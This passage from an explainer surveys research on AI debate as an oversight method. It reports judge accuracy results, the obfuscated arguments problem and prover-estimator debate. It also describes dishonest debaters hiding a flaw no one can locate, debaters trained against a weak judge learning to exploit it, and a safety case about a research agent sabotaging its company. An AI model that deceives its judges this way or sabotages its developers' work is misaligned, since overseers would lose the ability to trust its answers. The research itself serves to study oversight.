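Rahman and colleagues also ran 448 debates about the COVID-19 claims, with GPT-4o on both sides. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, about 10 points higher than after consultancy. The winning side was therefore about 2.3 times as likely to be right as wrong. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for judges with mainstream views and 4.7 points for sceptics, though the difference for sceptics could be due to chance.

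Debate also made the judges' confidence more appropriate. Their Brier score (lower is better) was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. The consultancy score is worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by always saying 50%.

Carro and colleagues tested less familiar subjects. They chose ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror" molecules, and wrote ten pairs of true and false statements about each. One pair concerns whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement in a pair, in three turns of up to 100 words. About half of the human judges started with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft don't exist.

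Among people who read a debate and then judged alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy group, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The rise after debate was statistically significant, but the debate group had started unusually low, so some of the rise may be a return to the average. The debate group's percentages imply that it had about 92 people. If they had all guessed, their final accuracy would be at least this far from 50% about one time in six.

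Two other groups also read debates before discussing them. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%, although neither rise was significant on its own. Averaged over all three groups, accuracy rose from about 48% to 58%. Debate therefore probably helps people on these questions, by closer to 10 points than 16.

AI judges gained much less. The table shows their accuracy when the researchers gave them no beliefs to start from.

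| AI judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%, so having an opponent made no clear difference for this judge.

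Both studies found that debate helps human judges and consultancy doesn't, but their results for AI judges conflict. Rahman and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy for every AI judge they tried. After debate, GPT-4o reached 78.5% accuracy when it played a person with a given background and beliefs, which was higher than the human judges' accuracy. They also tested AI judges on climate claims to see whether the results held outside COVID-19. Carro and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 did no better with debate than with consultancy. When it was told to hold the false general belief, debate lowered its accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1%, while consultancy raised it from 11% to 21%.

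Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information. Their AI judges had probably learned most of the facts in training, so debate could add little. The debaters in the COVID-19 study had sources to cite, so this explanation fits both results fairly well. Alternatively, debate may work best when the debaters are somewhat, but not vastly, more capable than the judge. This fits the COVID-19 study less well, because debate did better than consultancy there even though GPT-4o was both debater and judge.

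Some of the conflict may also come from the instructions. Carro and colleagues told the judges to answer from an assigned point of view, but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that kept its false belief may have been following the first instruction rather than misunderstanding the debate.

### Sincere and assigned arguments

In consultancy, a model argues for whichever answer the experimenter chose, but a model that rationalises without being told to may believe its conclusion. If models argue better for what they believe, consultancy will underestimate how often a judge would accept a wrong answer that the model believes.

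In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) looked for such a difference on moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. They put 300 questions to four models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, asking each question five times, and treated a model's most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and kept the 145 on which no model's answer changed. The models argued both sides of these questions, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the debates.

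All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, and the same was true in consultancy. But when another model, GPT-5-chat, compared single arguments that the same model had written for each side, it usually preferred the ones against that model's belief, rating them clearer and more relevant. Carro and colleagues (2025) suggest, by analogy with people, that arguing against a belief takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments.

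The judge's opinions may explain why sincere arguments won. Across repeated debates on the same question, the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose its usual side about 85% of the time, even with different debaters. If it shared most of the debaters' beliefs, the side they believed would tend to win regardless of how well they argued. The judge would also have been harder to persuade when the debaters argued against their beliefs, which might have led them to write better arguments for that side. To separate these effects, researchers could measure the judge's opinion first and look only at questions where it disagrees with the debater.

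The 2025 study treats the persuasiveness of sincere arguments as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues offers some evidence against that claim. Panels of seven AI judges read a debate and then discussed it. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a right answer in 16.5% of cases and a wrong one in 8.6%. In panels of different models, minority judges gave up a right answer in 11.1% of cases and a wrong one in 27.8%.

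Neither result tests the claim well. The 2025 questions have no agreed answers, so a debater could be insincere without being wrong. The panel judges discussed the debate and then each gave a verdict, but they weren't rewarded for exposing one another's mistakes.

### Flaws that nobody can find

In the example about counting primes, Bob has to know which half of Alice's count is wrong. Barnes (2020) described the obfuscated arguments problem, which arises when he doesn't. A dishonest debater breaks an easy question into hard pieces, so that both debaters know the argument has a flaw but neither can find it.

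*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains Barnes's example, which uses a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test will show that the number isn't prime, but it won't reveal the factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them. Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. At least one of these claims is false, but Bob can't tell which. If he challenges the wrong range, Alice defends a true statement and appears to win.

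This problem arose unplanned in Barnes's experiments. It is a serious problem for debate as a test of reasoning, because a false argument can survive an honest and competent opponent.

One remedy is to make the debaters write out the whole argument in enough detail for a human to check any part. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, developed an approach of this kind in which the honest side can always win with a feasible amount of computation. But writing everything out gives up much of debate's appeal, which was that the debaters could go straight to the disputed point.

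In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, only has to give each one a probability rather than say which is false. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She breaks that subclaim down, and the process repeats until a human can judge what is left. At each stage, Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she got its direction right, and loses if she got it wrong.

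Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, one of them is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true but says they can't all be true. If Alice picks one at random and says 90% is too low, she will probably be right, but she gains little because Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, his error shrinks to about 1 point. Alice needs a large error to win, and Bob's only large error is on the false subclaim, which she can't identify.

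Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can keep a dishonest Alice from profiting on average, using not much more computation than she does. An honest Alice can also win, because if Bob lies, his probabilities must eventually conflict with one another or with the human's judgement. Later rounds carry larger rewards, so her later gains outweigh any earlier losses.

Her guarantee requires two assumptions. She must be able to answer every subclaim correctly, and her argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims add up to only a small doubt about the conclusion. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong,

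probability that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε.

Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and we conclude that most studies favour the drug. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that conclusion, which gives a ρ of 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of being wrong. An argument with ten steps that all have to be right has a ρ of 10, so a 1% chance of error in each step could add up to a 10% chance that the argument fails.

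If every way of breaking down a true claim is unstable, Bob can defeat the claim by giving low probabilities to many of its subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their method can't tell true claims from false ones when the arguments are unstable. A defeat in this kind of debate therefore doesn't show that Alice's reasoning was bad.

The guarantees also become weaker or require more computation as arguments grow. Each subclaim added to a step multiplies the computation Bob may need by about eight, so steps must have few subclaims. The reward guaranteed to an honest Alice shrinks with every level of the argument. With a ρ of 4 and five levels, it is 1/4,096 of the most she can win in the final round, which could be too small to learn from easily.

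Three of the researchers found and fixed an error in how an earlier version of the proof defined stability. The corrected version, dated July 2026, still assumes that the human answers the final small questions correctly.

### Blaming the advocate for the judge's mistakes

Human judges are less reliable than the proof assumes. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that changing how a side presented its argument moved 369 human judges an average of 8.6 percentage points toward that side, whether it was right or wrong. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* that even the best AI judges they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, had inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of difficult cases.

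If a judge accepts 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, the arguments for the wrong answers may be nearly as good as the others, or the judge may have missed their mistakes. A second judge who knows the subject could read the same transcripts. If she accepts 80% of the right answers but only 20% of the wrong ones, the arguments differed in ways the first judge missed. She should also have to point to the flaw in each argument she rejects, since otherwise she may be relying on what she already knew about the answer.

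This matters most when developers want to use debate to make a system safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) outlines an argument that an AI research agent trained by debate would not sabotage its company's work. One of its four main claims is that an agent that does well at debate is mostly honest. That claim fails if the agent can do well by exploiting its judge. According to Carro and colleagues, Wells and colleagues (2026) found that training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematics but also taught debaters to exploit the judge.

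Even with a perfect judge, a model's skill at arguing an assigned side doesn't show that it rationalises when a user asks an open question, because it may argue for the wrong side only when told to.

Researchers can get closer to ordinary use by letting the model choose its side, as Kenton and colleagues did in one version of their debates. Suppose a model chooses the right answer to 90 of 100 questions, and a judge accepts 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. About 90.5% of the accepted answers are right, compared with 90% of all its answers. The judge's acceptance is therefore very little evidence that an answer is right, but a user would still have good reason to trust the model's choice.
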